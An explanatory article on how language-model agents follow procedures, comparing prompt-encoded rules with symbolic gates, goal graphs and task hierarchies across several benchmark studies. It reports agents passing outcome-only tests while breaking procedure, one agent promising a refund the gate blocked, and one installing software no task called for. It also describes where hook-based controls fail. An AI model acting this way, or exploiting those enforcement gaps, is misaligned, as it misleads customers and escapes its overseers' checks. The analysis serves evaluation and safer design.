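# Neurosymbolic and Neural Agents: Procedure-Following and Interpretability

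## Agents, procedures and two ways of representing them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network whose abilities are stored in a very large set of numerical weights, learned from text rather than written by hand. Companies use these agents for work that follows a procedure, such as paying refunds, releasing software or moving stock. A procedure is a set of rules that specify which steps are required, allowed or forbidden, in what order and under what conditions.

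A developer can give a machine a procedure in two ways. One is to convey it to a neural network, through training or written instructions, and rely on the network to follow it. The other is to write it as explicit symbols (rules, plans, or a state machine, which is a fixed list of situations with the permitted moves between them) for ordinary software to execute. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two approaches. According to Scientific American, neural networks are fast and creative but make things up and are unreliable outside their training data, while symbolic systems have clear workings and reason well but cope badly with messy material such as human language. The magazine's example of a combination is Stockfish, a chess program that pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Chess is an easier case than a refund policy because its rules are complete and nobody argues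 about what they mean.

### How an agent runs

*Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. A tool is a function that the developer's software offers to the model, such as one that looks up an order, sends a message or pays a refund.

1. The software sends the model a prompt. It contains standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of the tools with the inputs each one takes.
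2. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces its next call. The loop stops when the model returns something other than a call.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same cycle, and lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Every action passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, and a program can inspect it at that point. In the basic form of the loop, the model keeps no separate record of the task between calls, so its representation of the task at step 40 is whatever it computes from the text of the first 39 steps.

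The surrounding software is called the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Harnesses usually keep records too. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file. An ordered record of the actions and results of one run is called a trace.

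### A refund procedure with five rules

Suppose a shop gives its refund agent these rules.

| Rule | Kind | What a checker needs | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: verify identity before opening the order | ordering rule | the sequence of steps | when the agent opens the order |
| R2: refund only orders under 30 days old | prohibition | the order's date and today's | at the refund |
| R3: never refund more than the customer paid | limit on a value | the price paid and all earlier refunds | at the refund |
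| R4: tell the customer the outcome before closing the case | obligation | the content of the messages | when the case closes, or when time runs out |
| R5: make reasonable exceptions for hardship | matter of judgment | the customer's circumstances, and a view of what is reasonable | when a reviewer disagrees |

R3 looks trivial and has a trap in it. Let $p$ be the price paid and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ the refunds so far on one order. The rule requires

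$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n \le p$$

after every refund. A program that compares only the current refund with the price would let through two refunds of 50 dollars on an 80-dollar order, since each is below 80. So even a plain numerical limit needs some memory of the case.

R1 and R4 both involve one thing happening before another, but an agent that opens no orders satisfies R1. An agent that does nothing fails R4, at least on the natural reading, because the customer is supposed to hear something eventually. A program can block a forbidden step before it happens, but it can respond to an omission only by refusing to close the case or by raising an alarm when a deadline passes. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express both "never A before B" and "eventually C".

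R5 is a different kind of rule, and the notation in *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail policies, can express the difference. *DRIP-R* treats a policy as a sequence of statements $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ and attaches to each statement $p_i$ a set of $k_i$ plausible interpretations, where $k_i$ may be 1. The author of a rule like R3 aims for $k_i = 1$, but R5 will always have more than one plausible interpretation. A decent answer to a customer in hardship could be a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement or escalation to a human, which are four of the benchmark's seven outcome categories. Even rules that look exact can be ambiguous, because "30 days old" might run from the purchase or from the delivery.

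R5 also conflicts with R2. Suppose a customer who spent three weeks in hospital asks to return a coat on day 34. R2 forbids the refund, but R5 may allow it. If a program enforces R2 literally, R5 has no effect on late returns unless the programmer has included a way to make exceptions, such as a supervisor's approval.

### The right result by a forbidden route

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket bought 12 days ago for 80 dollars. The agent opens the order from the number in the message, refunds the 80 dollars to the original card, tells the customer and closes the case. It never verifies the customer's identity. The refund was due, and the shop's final order records match those of a correct run, but the agent would handle the request the same way if it came from someone using another customer's order number.

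A test that looks only at the final state passes this run. That is how Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built what has become a widely used test of such agents. One language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent under test has a set of tools and a policy document. The score is a product,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the single correct one and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues point out the gap themselves: an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, break the policy, and still score 1. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the same benchmark as giving zero to any agent that violates any rule, which the scoring formula does not support.

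Agents can complete a task successfully while violating the procedure, but how often this happens depends heavily on which rules one counts. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and classed between 27 and 78 per cent of the successful runs as "corrupt" because of violations. However, GPT-5 was the judge, including of its own runs, and the six grounds for disqualification include leaving a customer's question unanswered, which is poor service but breaks none of R1 to R5. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested on τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. Many of these violations were probably of one kind, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which occurred in 128 of 140 Claude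 traces. This breaks the protocol but need not change the final database.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in a program

Training can encode a rule in a network's weights. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and reports that the model calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. Nobody can point to where the weights encode this behavior, or edit it like a line of text.

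More often the rule sits in the prompt. τ-bench, for example, inserts the policy word for word into the agent's standing instructions, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* notes. Such text makes the right action more likely, perhaps very likely with a good model, but the wrong action remains possible. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to the instruction files that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, describes their contents as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping a file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, and warns that when two rules conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses in its own product, also acknowledges that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may drop out when the harness summarizes it to fit the space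 available.

A rule can instead be written in a program. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* explains how a developer can attach a small script that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The script receives the tool's name and inputs. If it exits with code 2, the harness blocks the call and passes the reason back to the model, which can then try something else. Implementing R3 this way would take a few lines. The script runs regardless of what the network has computed or how persuasive the customer has been.

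Enforcing a rule with a program has weak points that are easy to miss. A script that checks only the file-editing tools will not catch changes the agent makes to a file through a shell command. If a script crashes with an exit code other than the one that blocks the action, and produces no valid output, the action goes ahead by default in most cases. A program therefore enforces a rule only at the point where it runs and only for the actions it covers.

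Real systems split the rules between the two places. In τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances exist only as text, and the agent itself fills in the number of bags to charge for. Developers can also build a rule into a tool's parameters. OpenAI advises against asking the model for inputs that the software already has. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should not take an order number, so the agent cannot refund the wrong order.

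### Ways of combining networks and symbols

The best-known classification of these combinations comes from a talk that the computer scientist Henry Kautz gave at the AAAI conference in 2020. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) takes its categories from that talk. Kautz distinguished six types. In Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine. Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that uses a network to guide its search. In Neuro | Symbolic, a network turns raw input such as pixels into symbols, and a reasoning system works on those symbols. Another type covers ordinary language processing, in which a network takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output. The university's slides set this type aside as mostly off topic. The remaining types bring symbols into a network's training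 or internal structure.

The taxonomy is older than today's agents and sorts systems by how their parts connect. For an agent that has to follow a procedure, it is more useful to ask what the symbols are used for.

**Symbols can determine the steps.** Anthropic calls this arrangement a workflow, in which predefined code paths direct the model, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs itself. A refund workflow would verify identity, open the order, test eligibility, pay the refund and notify the customer, always in that sequence. It would use the network only to read the customer's messages and draft replies. R1 holds because every path to the order passes through verification. But the workflow is rigid. It can handle a customer who changes their mind halfway, or asks for two things at once, only if someone planned a path for that case. A goal graph, a stored diagram of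 which goals must precede others, can make the workflow more flexible by fixing only those dependencies.

**A symbolic program can check the network's steps.** The network proposes each action, and the program allows or blocks it. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench similar to the refund example. A customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and have the refund sent to a Mastercard. The policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. As the agent looks things up, the software copies the facts into a ledger, a structured record of the customer and the orders. When the agent tries to refund the Mastercard, a gate consults the ledger, blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model. But the agent has already told the customer that the Mastercard refund is coming, because the gate checks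 only writes to the database, not what the agent says. A shield is a gate of this kind that checks each action against formal rules.

**Symbols can be used in training only.** A developer could run the agent through thousands of simulated cases, have a program score each trace against R1 to R4, train the network on the scores, and then deploy the network without the program. Any effect of the scoring would be in the network's weights, and nothing would check the refunds the agent issues after deployment.

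These arrangements can be combined. Anthropic also offers hooks for decisions that need judgment, in which the harness sends the proposed action to a Claude model and acts on its yes-or-no answer. Such a hook might suit R5. The software guarantees that the model is consulted every time, but the decision still comes from a neural network.

### Why "purely neural" is a matter of degree

No agent consists of a network alone, because code has to run the loop that calls the network. Even a minimal harness imposes symbolic limits. For example, OpenAI's strict mode forces each tool call to fit a schema, a formal description of the permitted inputs, and another setting restricts the model to a subset of its tools. If any symbolic code made an agent neurosymbolic, the term would be useless because it would apply to every agent.

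Purely neural and neurosymbolic agents can usefully be distinguished by how they handle procedures. A purely neural agent's procedure exists only in its prompt and its network's weights, and no program checks or chooses its steps. In a neurosymbolic agent, the network and explicit symbolic structures share the work of choosing, checking or recording steps. For example, code that compares a refund with the price paid makes an agent neurosymbolic, but a schema that only requires the refund to be a number does not, because any number fits. LedgerAgent's ledger counts as sharing the work, but a log that nobody reads until the run is over does not. An agent that used symbolic structures only in training is purely neural when it runs. Some cases are borderline, such as τ-bench, whose tools enforce some of the policy's restrictions in code and leave others to the written text. Researchers also disagree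 over whether coding agents with elaborate harnesses should be called neurosymbolic.

### Three properties

**Verifiable adherence.** Procedural adherence is the degree to which a trace satisfies the procedure, whatever the final result. It is verifiable when someone can establish it without relying on the agent's own account, for example by checking the trace afterwards or by showing in advance that the software permits no trace that breaks the rule. Cao and colleagues score policy compliance as 1 if the agent's action at every step $t$ satisfies the policy and 0 otherwise, so a single breach fails the whole run. They also check whether the agent's statements about the policy match the policy, whether the actions it claims match the actions it took, and whether the data it reports match the data it retrieved. Such checks matter for R4 because an agent that tells the customer "your refund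 is on its way" when it has paid nothing has sent a message before closing the case, but has not told the customer the outcome. A program can test R1 to R3 from dates, amounts and the order of calls, but testing R4 requires interpreting the message. Cao and colleagues use a language model for that sort of check, so the model's errors can affect the verdict.

An agent has a **consistent internal representation** if it represents the same situation in the same way, keeps doing so over time, and acts on what it represents. In a program, this can be as simple as a field that is set to "identity verified: no" until a successful check changes it, and a rule that reads the field before opening an order. In a neural network, the equivalent, if there is one, is a pattern of internal activity that the model recomputes from the growing conversation at each call. That pattern might change because the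 customer phrased something differently, or it might stay the same but not affect the next action. A consistent representation can also be wrong. For example, a ledger can consistently hold the wrong order date, which is a failure of grounding, the link between a symbol and the fact it is meant to stand for.

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence on this. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

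$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark averages it over tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. Those figures are history now. They do show an agent treating one underlying case differently when the conversation varied, though they cannot tell us whether the network represented the case differently or simply drew a different next step from the same representation.

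**Interpretability** is the degree to which a person checking the agent can find out what it did and why, and can predict what it would do in a new case. The trace shows fairly well what the agent did. How well the checker can find out why depends largely on where the decision was made. When LedgerAgent's gate stops a payment and gives the payment rule as its reason, the reason is faithful, meaning it reports what produced the behaviour, because that condition in the code stopped the payment. No such condition produced the network's choice to propose the Mastercard. The checker can ask the model for an explanation, read its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting) or examine the network's internal activity, but none of these is guaranteed to give a faithful account.

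An agent can have one of these properties without the others. In the tablet case, the gate kept the payment within the policy, but the network had just promised the customer the opposite, even though the order's payment method was already in its context.

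## The case for writing the procedure down in symbols

A language model can often recite a procedure correctly and then go wrong while carrying it out, because it skips a prerequisite, acts too early or loses count. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that in such cases the model usually has the knowledge it needs but lacks an explicit representation of the procedure that people and programs can read, correct and reuse. It may know what a software deployment involves, for example, and still produce an invalid sequence of steps. The remedy is to let ordinary software hold the steps and their dependencies, and to keep the neural network for the work it does well, such as reading messages, recognizing objects and filling in details that nobody wrote down.

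### Structure and variables

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a theoretical argument for symbols in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". They pointed out that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds thoughts out of reusable parts has this property automatically, since the same parts and the same rule of combination yield both sentences. A network that only associates inputs with outputs may or may not have it, depending on what it learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, but they said the explanation of its thinking would then lie at the level of the symbols.

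The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasized variables in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A variable is a placeholder that any value can fill, so a rule stated over variables covers values that nobody has tried. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network tended to answer 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A person who saw the same examples would conclude that the output equals the input. The shop's rule R3, that total refunds on an order may never exceed its price, is also stated over variables, so a program applies it to a two-million-dollar order as readily as to an 80-dollar one.

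Marcus's networks were tiny, and today's language models copy binary numbers without trouble, so the argument is now much weaker as a claim about what networks cannot learn. It holds up better as a claim about how we find out what a system has learned. We can read the rule in the program, whereas we have to test the network on some cases and hope it behaves the same way on the rest.

Leung, Shen and Ye place their work in this debate and are fairly open about the tradeoffs. Localist representations, where one symbol stands for one thing, can be inspected and combined systematically, but they are brittle and someone has to build them. Distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units of a network, are robust and learned from data, but nobody can read them directly.

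### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) based a design on the argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They hold that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful as approximate sources of knowledge and generators of candidate plans. An external verifier then uses an explicit model of the domain to accept or reject each candidate. The verifier must be sound, meaning it accepts only plans that are valid according to that model.

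Suppose a language model proposes to open a customer's order, verify the customer's identity and pay the refund. The verifier simulates the plan one step at a time. Opening an order has the precondition "identity verified", which is false at the start, so the plan fails at its first step. The verifier returns the reason, and the model tries again with the steps in a different order. Once the verifier accepts a plan, it no longer matters how unreliable the model was. If each attempt is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining a valid plan within $k$ attempts is

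$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

which is about 97 per cent for $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$. The chance of accepting an invalid plan is zero throughout. When the loop fails, it fails by producing no plan, and a shop would usually prefer that to a wrong payment.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim that LLM-Modulo also has an advantage over traditional planning software. A classical planner searches through possible sequences of actions, which can take a long time, and it can handle only problems that its formal language can express. They argue that LLM-Modulo largely avoids both limitations because the language model supplies the ideas, and that it still keeps the guarantee.

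The guarantee is only as good as the verifier's model of the domain, though. If the programmer forgot rule R1, the verifier will accept a plan that breaks it. The "can't" in the title is also less accurate now, since frontier models plan far better than those of 2024. The design still works with better models, which raise $p$ and shorten the loop, but its value comes to depend on how much harm the remaining errors would do.

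### How a goal graph works

LLM-Modulo needs someone to supply the explicit model. Leung, Shen and Ye propose to extract much of it from documents as a goal graph. Each node is a goal, such as "craft planks" or "deploy web service", with the conditions it needs and the result it produces. Each link connects a goal to another that must come first. They call this procedural memory, meaning knowledge of how to do things, and distinguish it from an agent's stored facts and records of past episodes. In *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, Leung, Wang and Shen (2025) built and tested a version for the video game Minecraft, where a player gathers raw materials and crafts them into better and better tools.

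Leung, Wang and Shen split 514 pages of the Minecraft wiki and 859 recipe files from the game into chunks and gave each chunk to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For every goal it found, the model wrote a name, a description, the tools and materials required, and the outcome. Separate chunks often describe the same goal, so software compared each new goal with the most similar existing one using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. If the names and conditions both matched above a threshold of 0.92, the software discarded the new goal as a duplicate. If only the conditions matched, it stored the new name as an alias. Otherwise it added the goal to the graph as a node. It then linked goals wherever the outcome of one matched a precondition of another. The finished graph had 703 nodes and 1,653 links.

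*Retrieval.* When the agent receives an instruction such as "craft a diamond axe", the software finds the three goals with the most similar names, and a language model picks one. On 660 reworded instructions, the three models tested chose correctly about 99 per cent of the time, against 87 to 95 per cent when they had to name the goal without the graph. The software then follows the links down from the chosen goal and collects every direct and indirect prerequisite. It skips goals it has already visited because it could otherwise loop forever. For example, a player can turn iron ingots into a block of iron and the block back into ingots.

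A diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots and more sticks, and the ingots require ore, a furnace and fuel. These links give a partial order, in which the furnace must come before the ingots but the player can make sticks before or after the furnace. The software adds up all the materials and gives the list and the tree of goals to a language model, which writes a numbered plan. The successful plan for the axe calls for eight sticks, two for each of three pickaxes and two for the axe itself. Without the dependency graph, the same model planned for four sticks and ran out.

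In some domains, leaving the order of steps open could be dangerous. Leung, Shen and Ye give the example of an operation that requires staff to stabilize the patient and review the insurance. Neither step depends on the other, so they recommend writing the urgency into the graph as a dependency or a priority.

The agent replans when a step fails because an item is missing. The game reports the item and the quantity, and the software looks up the item's prerequisites and calculates the materials. The model then writes the extra steps, and the agent inserts them into the existing plan without changing the rest.

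Designers must choose separately how strictly the graph constrains the agent. Leung, Shen and Ye describe a range from a soft prompt, in which the model only reads the graph as text, to a hard gate, in which software rejects any action whose prerequisites are not yet complete. The Minecraft agent was at the soft end. No program checked its plan against the graph before it acted, so the results measure how much the graph helped the model, not how well a graph would enforce a procedure.

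### The Minecraft results

Leung, Wang and Shen ran 66 crafting tasks in seven groups, 30 times each, with two language models as planners. A separate model, STEVE-1, turned each step into keyboard and mouse controls. They compared the goal graph with three alternatives: a planner with a few examples and no reference material; GraphRAG, a widely used method that turns documents into a graph of things and their relations; and a hierarchy made from the recipe files alone. All of them could replan after a failure. The table gives success rates in per cent.

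| Task group | Goal graph, Llama 3.2-Vision | Best alternative, Llama 3.2-Vision | Goal graph, Gemma 3 | Best alternative, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Stone | 80.0 | 57.4 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Iron | 74.0 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Gold | 72.3 | 7.5 | 72.2 | 5.3 |
| Diamond | 66.1 | 0 | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| Redstone | 49.4 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 12.7 |
| Armor | 54.4 | 31.8 | 55.6 | 35.4 |

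The graph makes little difference on short tasks. On gold and diamond, the two hardest tiers, the agent usually succeeds with the graph and almost never succeeds without it, at least with Llama. The confidence intervals there are about seven points either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

Two of the alternatives also used graphs. GraphRAG processed the same documents with the same model and produced 12,388 nodes, but the agent that used it sometimes did worse than the one with no reference material. When asked about a stone axe, GraphRAG returned everything connected to stone. The recipe hierarchy did list prerequisites, and it kept up fairly well as far as iron. But recipes omit which tool a player needs to mine a given material, which the goal graph included from the wiki. So the symbols have to represent the dependencies between steps, and include enough of them for the task.

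A second experiment removed parts of the information from the prompt and scored the written plans without playing the game. When the prompt included the computed list of materials, between 83 and 100 per cent of plans could have reached their goal. Without the list, at most 37 per cent could, whether or not the prompt included the tree of goals. For Gemma 3, adding the tree to the list lowered the score from 95 to 83 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a program doing sums that the model does badly, and less of it from the model's reading of the goal structure. The scoring is also circular, because Leung, Wang and Shen took the correct materials and their order from the goal graph.

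They also tested a messier source by having a language model rewrite the recipes as ordinary prose and building a new graph from that prose. Plan quality fell by three points for two of the models and by 17 for Gemma 3. Typical errors were failing to mention fuel for the furnace and overestimating how much one act of mining yields.

All this evidence comes from one unusually well-documented game, whose recipe files are already close to a goal graph. The planners, Llama 3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion), were modest when the experiment ran and are old now. Nobody has shown that a current frontier model would miscount the sticks. Leung, Shen and Ye acknowledge that their examples from software, medicine and manufacturing are illustrations rather than tests.

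They also raise two deeper difficulties. First, the graph is supposed to correct ordering errors, but a model prone to those errors writes it. They therefore advise treating an extracted graph as a hypothesis and having experts review it where the stakes are high. Second, the graph contains no loops, so it cannot express a procedure such as "fix the bug, test again, repeat until the test passes", which is common in software engineering. The agent can also wrongly mark a goal as met and then follow the graph to the next step.

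### Smaller models with a task hierarchy

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, tested structure outside Minecraft, using handwritten hierarchical task networks. Planning researchers have used this format for decades. It breaks a task into subtasks in a fixed order, and breaks those down further until each is small enough to carry out. For example, processing a travel request is broken into understanding the request, then choosing a departing flight, then a returning flight, then accommodation. Choosing a departing flight is broken into understanding the flight-search tool, then writing a suitable flight into the notes.

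The ProcLLM system keeps the subtasks in a list and shows the language model only the first. The model reads and writes files until it requests a check. A second call to a language model then checks whether the subtask is complete. If it is, the software removes it from the list and shows the next one. If not, the model gets feedback and continues, for up to 100 cycles.

Hsiao and colleagues explain why this should help with a simple product. If $C_i$ is the text in front of the model at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the right action, the chance of getting through $H$ steps is

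$$\prod_{i=0}^{H-1} P(a_i \mid C_i).$$

Small changes in each factor have a large effect on the product. Over 20 steps, a model with 95 per cent accuracy per step completes about 36 per cent of runs, while one with 99 per cent accuracy completes about 82 per cent. Showing the model only one subtask at a time removes irrelevant material from $C_i$, which should raise every factor.

The results fit the prediction. On 43 travel requests, cut down from a harder public benchmark, GPT-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters) never booked even the first flight correctly without the hierarchy. With it, the model got the first flight right in 81 per cent of cases, both flights in 60 per cent, and both flights and the hotel in 40 per cent. The older Nemotron model, with 70 billion parameters, completed all three in 12 per cent of cases with the hierarchy, which is poor but better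 than the larger model's zero without it. On a block-stacking puzzle, as the number of blocks grew from three to nine, the 120-billion-parameter model fell below 5 per cent without a hierarchy but stayed at 70 per cent with one. A 20-billion-parameter model with the hierarchy also clearly beat the 120-billion-parameter model without it.

A baseline score of zero on booking a flight is suspicious, and Hsiao and colleagues looked into it. The bare model often alternated between reading the request and reading the problem specification until time ran out, because it never wrote anything in its notes. Nemotron took notes without being prompted. On the block puzzle, adding a few words about notes to the goal relieved the problem. So part of the gain comes from the hierarchy's instructions for using an unusual set of files, and the bare model might have done much better in a different harness.

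Building hierarchies by hand takes a lot of work, so it matters whether a model can write them instead. Hierarchies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better results than having none, but they were generally less specific than the human-written ones, and the gains were less consistent.

The hierarchy in ProcLLM orders the subtasks but does not confine the agent to them. In one run, the model wrote code that relied on a missing Python library, then tried to install the library from inside its own script, although no subtask called for this and nothing prevented it. Hsiao and colleagues warn that restrictions in a prompt, or even in a task network, do not sufficiently guard against unintended behavior. A language model also judges whether each step is done, so the order of the steps is enforced only if those judgments are right.

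### Rules learned from failed actions

A planner can also get its structure from experience. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents fail at long tasks in two ways. They drift from the goal, and they attempt actions that are impossible at that moment, such as putting down an object they are not holding. Wen and colleagues use a separate memory for each problem and build both from an agent's recorded attempts at 50 practice tasks.

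Successful attempts become blueprints, each an ordered list of stages with samples of the actions that completed them. Failed actions become small Python functions. Before each action, software builds a structured summary $g$ of what the agent has seen. A rule $f_r$ then takes the latest observation $o$, the summary and the proposed action $a$:

$$f_r(o, g, a) \rightarrow (c_r, m_r, u_r),$$

where $c_r$ is 1 or 0 for allowed or blocked, $m_r$ is an error message and $u_r$ a suggested correction. A language model writes the candidate rules, but software decides which to keep. It discards any rule that would have blocked even one action that worked in the recordings. From the remainder it repeatedly picks the rule that catches the most failures not yet covered. At run time, a language model proposes an action that suits the current stage, and the rules accept it or send it back for revision.

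Every method in the comparison used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The new agent succeeded on 94.78 per cent of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, against 88.81 per cent for the best of seven alternatives. It scored 51 per cent against 35 per cent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 94 per cent against 88 per cent on TextCraft, a crafting game.

Removing one memory at a time shows more clearly what each contributes. On the household tasks, removing the rules raised the share of invalid actions from 11.81 to 26.33 per cent. Removing the blueprints left that share nearly unchanged but lengthened the average run from 14.6 to 20.3 steps. Oddly, an agent with neither memory had a lower share of invalid actions (16.73 per cent) than one with blueprints alone. Blueprints without rules seem to have led the agent to attempt steps that the situation did not yet permit.

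Wen and colleagues also compared writing the rules as text in the prompt with writing them as executable code. Text rules cut invalid actions by almost half relative to no rules, but also lowered success from 88 to 84 per cent. Executable rules raised success to 94 per cent. They take this as evidence that a model performs badly when it has to advance a task and check its own actions at the same time. They may well be right, but the test had only 50 tasks, so the drop from 88 to 84 per cent is a difference of two tasks.

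More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that use a formal test throughout generation and search to check which actions are possible. With this test, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters beat larger networks that chose their actions directly.

Wen and colleagues count an action as invalid only if the environment refuses to carry it out, which is a problem for refunds. A simulated kitchen will not let an agent put down a plate it never picked up, so the agent can learn the rules from its failures. A payment system, however, will send money to the wrong card. An agent that learned only from refused actions would never discover R1, because the system lets it open an order without verifying the customer. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to specify which actions are permitted, even if the agent can learn from experience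 which ones are possible.

### The robot and the Tower of Hanoi

The most widely quoted comparison between the two approaches comes from robotics and uses the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one piece at a time, using a third place as a spare and never putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ pieces takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is seven for three pieces and 15 for four.

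Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared two systems on a version of the puzzle in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks instead of discs. The first was π0, an open vision-language-action model, which is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces arm movements. The Tufts University team trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The second system combined a symbolic planner with separately trained movement skills, and learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. The team also trained another version of π0 to follow short commands, such as "Pick the blue block", and gave it an optimal plan one command at a time.

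| Success rate (per cent) | π0 alone | π0 with an optimal plan | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87 | 59.6 | 99 |
| Three-block puzzle | 34 | 0 | 95 |
| Four-block puzzle, not in the training data | 0 | 0 | 78 |

The hybrid system also trained in 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for each version of π0, and used about one per cent of the energy.

The fairness of the comparison depends first on what information each system was given. Duggan and colleagues write that the hybrid learned its rules from demonstrations, "without manually specified task rules". That is true of the final step, in which a solver worked out a formal description of the domain. But the solver's input included high-level states joined by transitions that a human had labelled. The paper lists these "feasible transitions" among the training data and marks them as specific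 to the hybrid system. A complete enough set of legal transitions contains the rule about larger and smaller blocks, even if nobody wrote it out. At test time the planner also received exact descriptions of the start and the goal. π0 received camera images and the words "Play Towers of Hanoi", and had to learn the rule, the goal and the sequence from its training examples.

That imbalance probably explains less of the gap than one might expect, because π0 mostly lost on dexterity. If a system completes a single move with probability 0.87 and moves succeed or fail independently, it should finish seven in a row about 38 per cent of the time. π0 did so 34 per cent of the time. The hybrid, with a probability of 0.99 per move, should finish $0.99^7 \approx 93$ per cent of the time, and it finished 95 per cent. So the difference in single-move reliability is nearly enough to produce the headline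 result without any difference in planning. Duggan and colleagues agree that most of π0's failures were errors of execution, such as repeatedly missing a grasp. The version with the perfect plan supports this reading, since it had nothing left to plan but still never finished a game because it failed four moves in ten.

The training setup may have handicapped π0 further. Duggan and colleagues note in a footnote that they kept a default data conversion in π0's software that is meant for a different kind of recording, though they say switching it off did not change the overall pattern. They also expected the optimal plan to help, as similar guidance had in the original π0 work, and can only speculate about why it did not.

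The hybrid's dexterity could plausibly be a benefit of symbols. Its structure assigns a separate small skill to each operation and limits that skill's input to the relevant objects, which makes each skill easier to learn. But the hybrid also had an object detector trained for these blocks, and the experiment cannot separate the detector's effect from that of the symbolic structure.

The four-block puzzle is better evidence for the symbolic side. The correct first move with three blocks puts the smallest block on the target platform, but with four it belongs on the spare one. Both versions of π0 played as if there were only three blocks, even the one explicitly told to use the middle platform. The hybrid, which had never seen a whole game of any size, planned the longer solution and completed it 78 per cent of the time. Marcus's argument about variables predicts this kind of generalization,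 and π0's failure looks a lot like that of the network that kept answering 1110.

Even here, a neural planner would have been a stronger baseline. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, and 84 per cent of its plans were optimal and the other 16 per cent were invalid. They conclude that such models are not reliable planners. But a program can check a Hanoi plan in microseconds, so an LLM-Modulo loop would catch the invalid plans. Nobody tested the obvious combination, in which GPT-5 writes the plan and the hybrid's well-trained skills carry it out.

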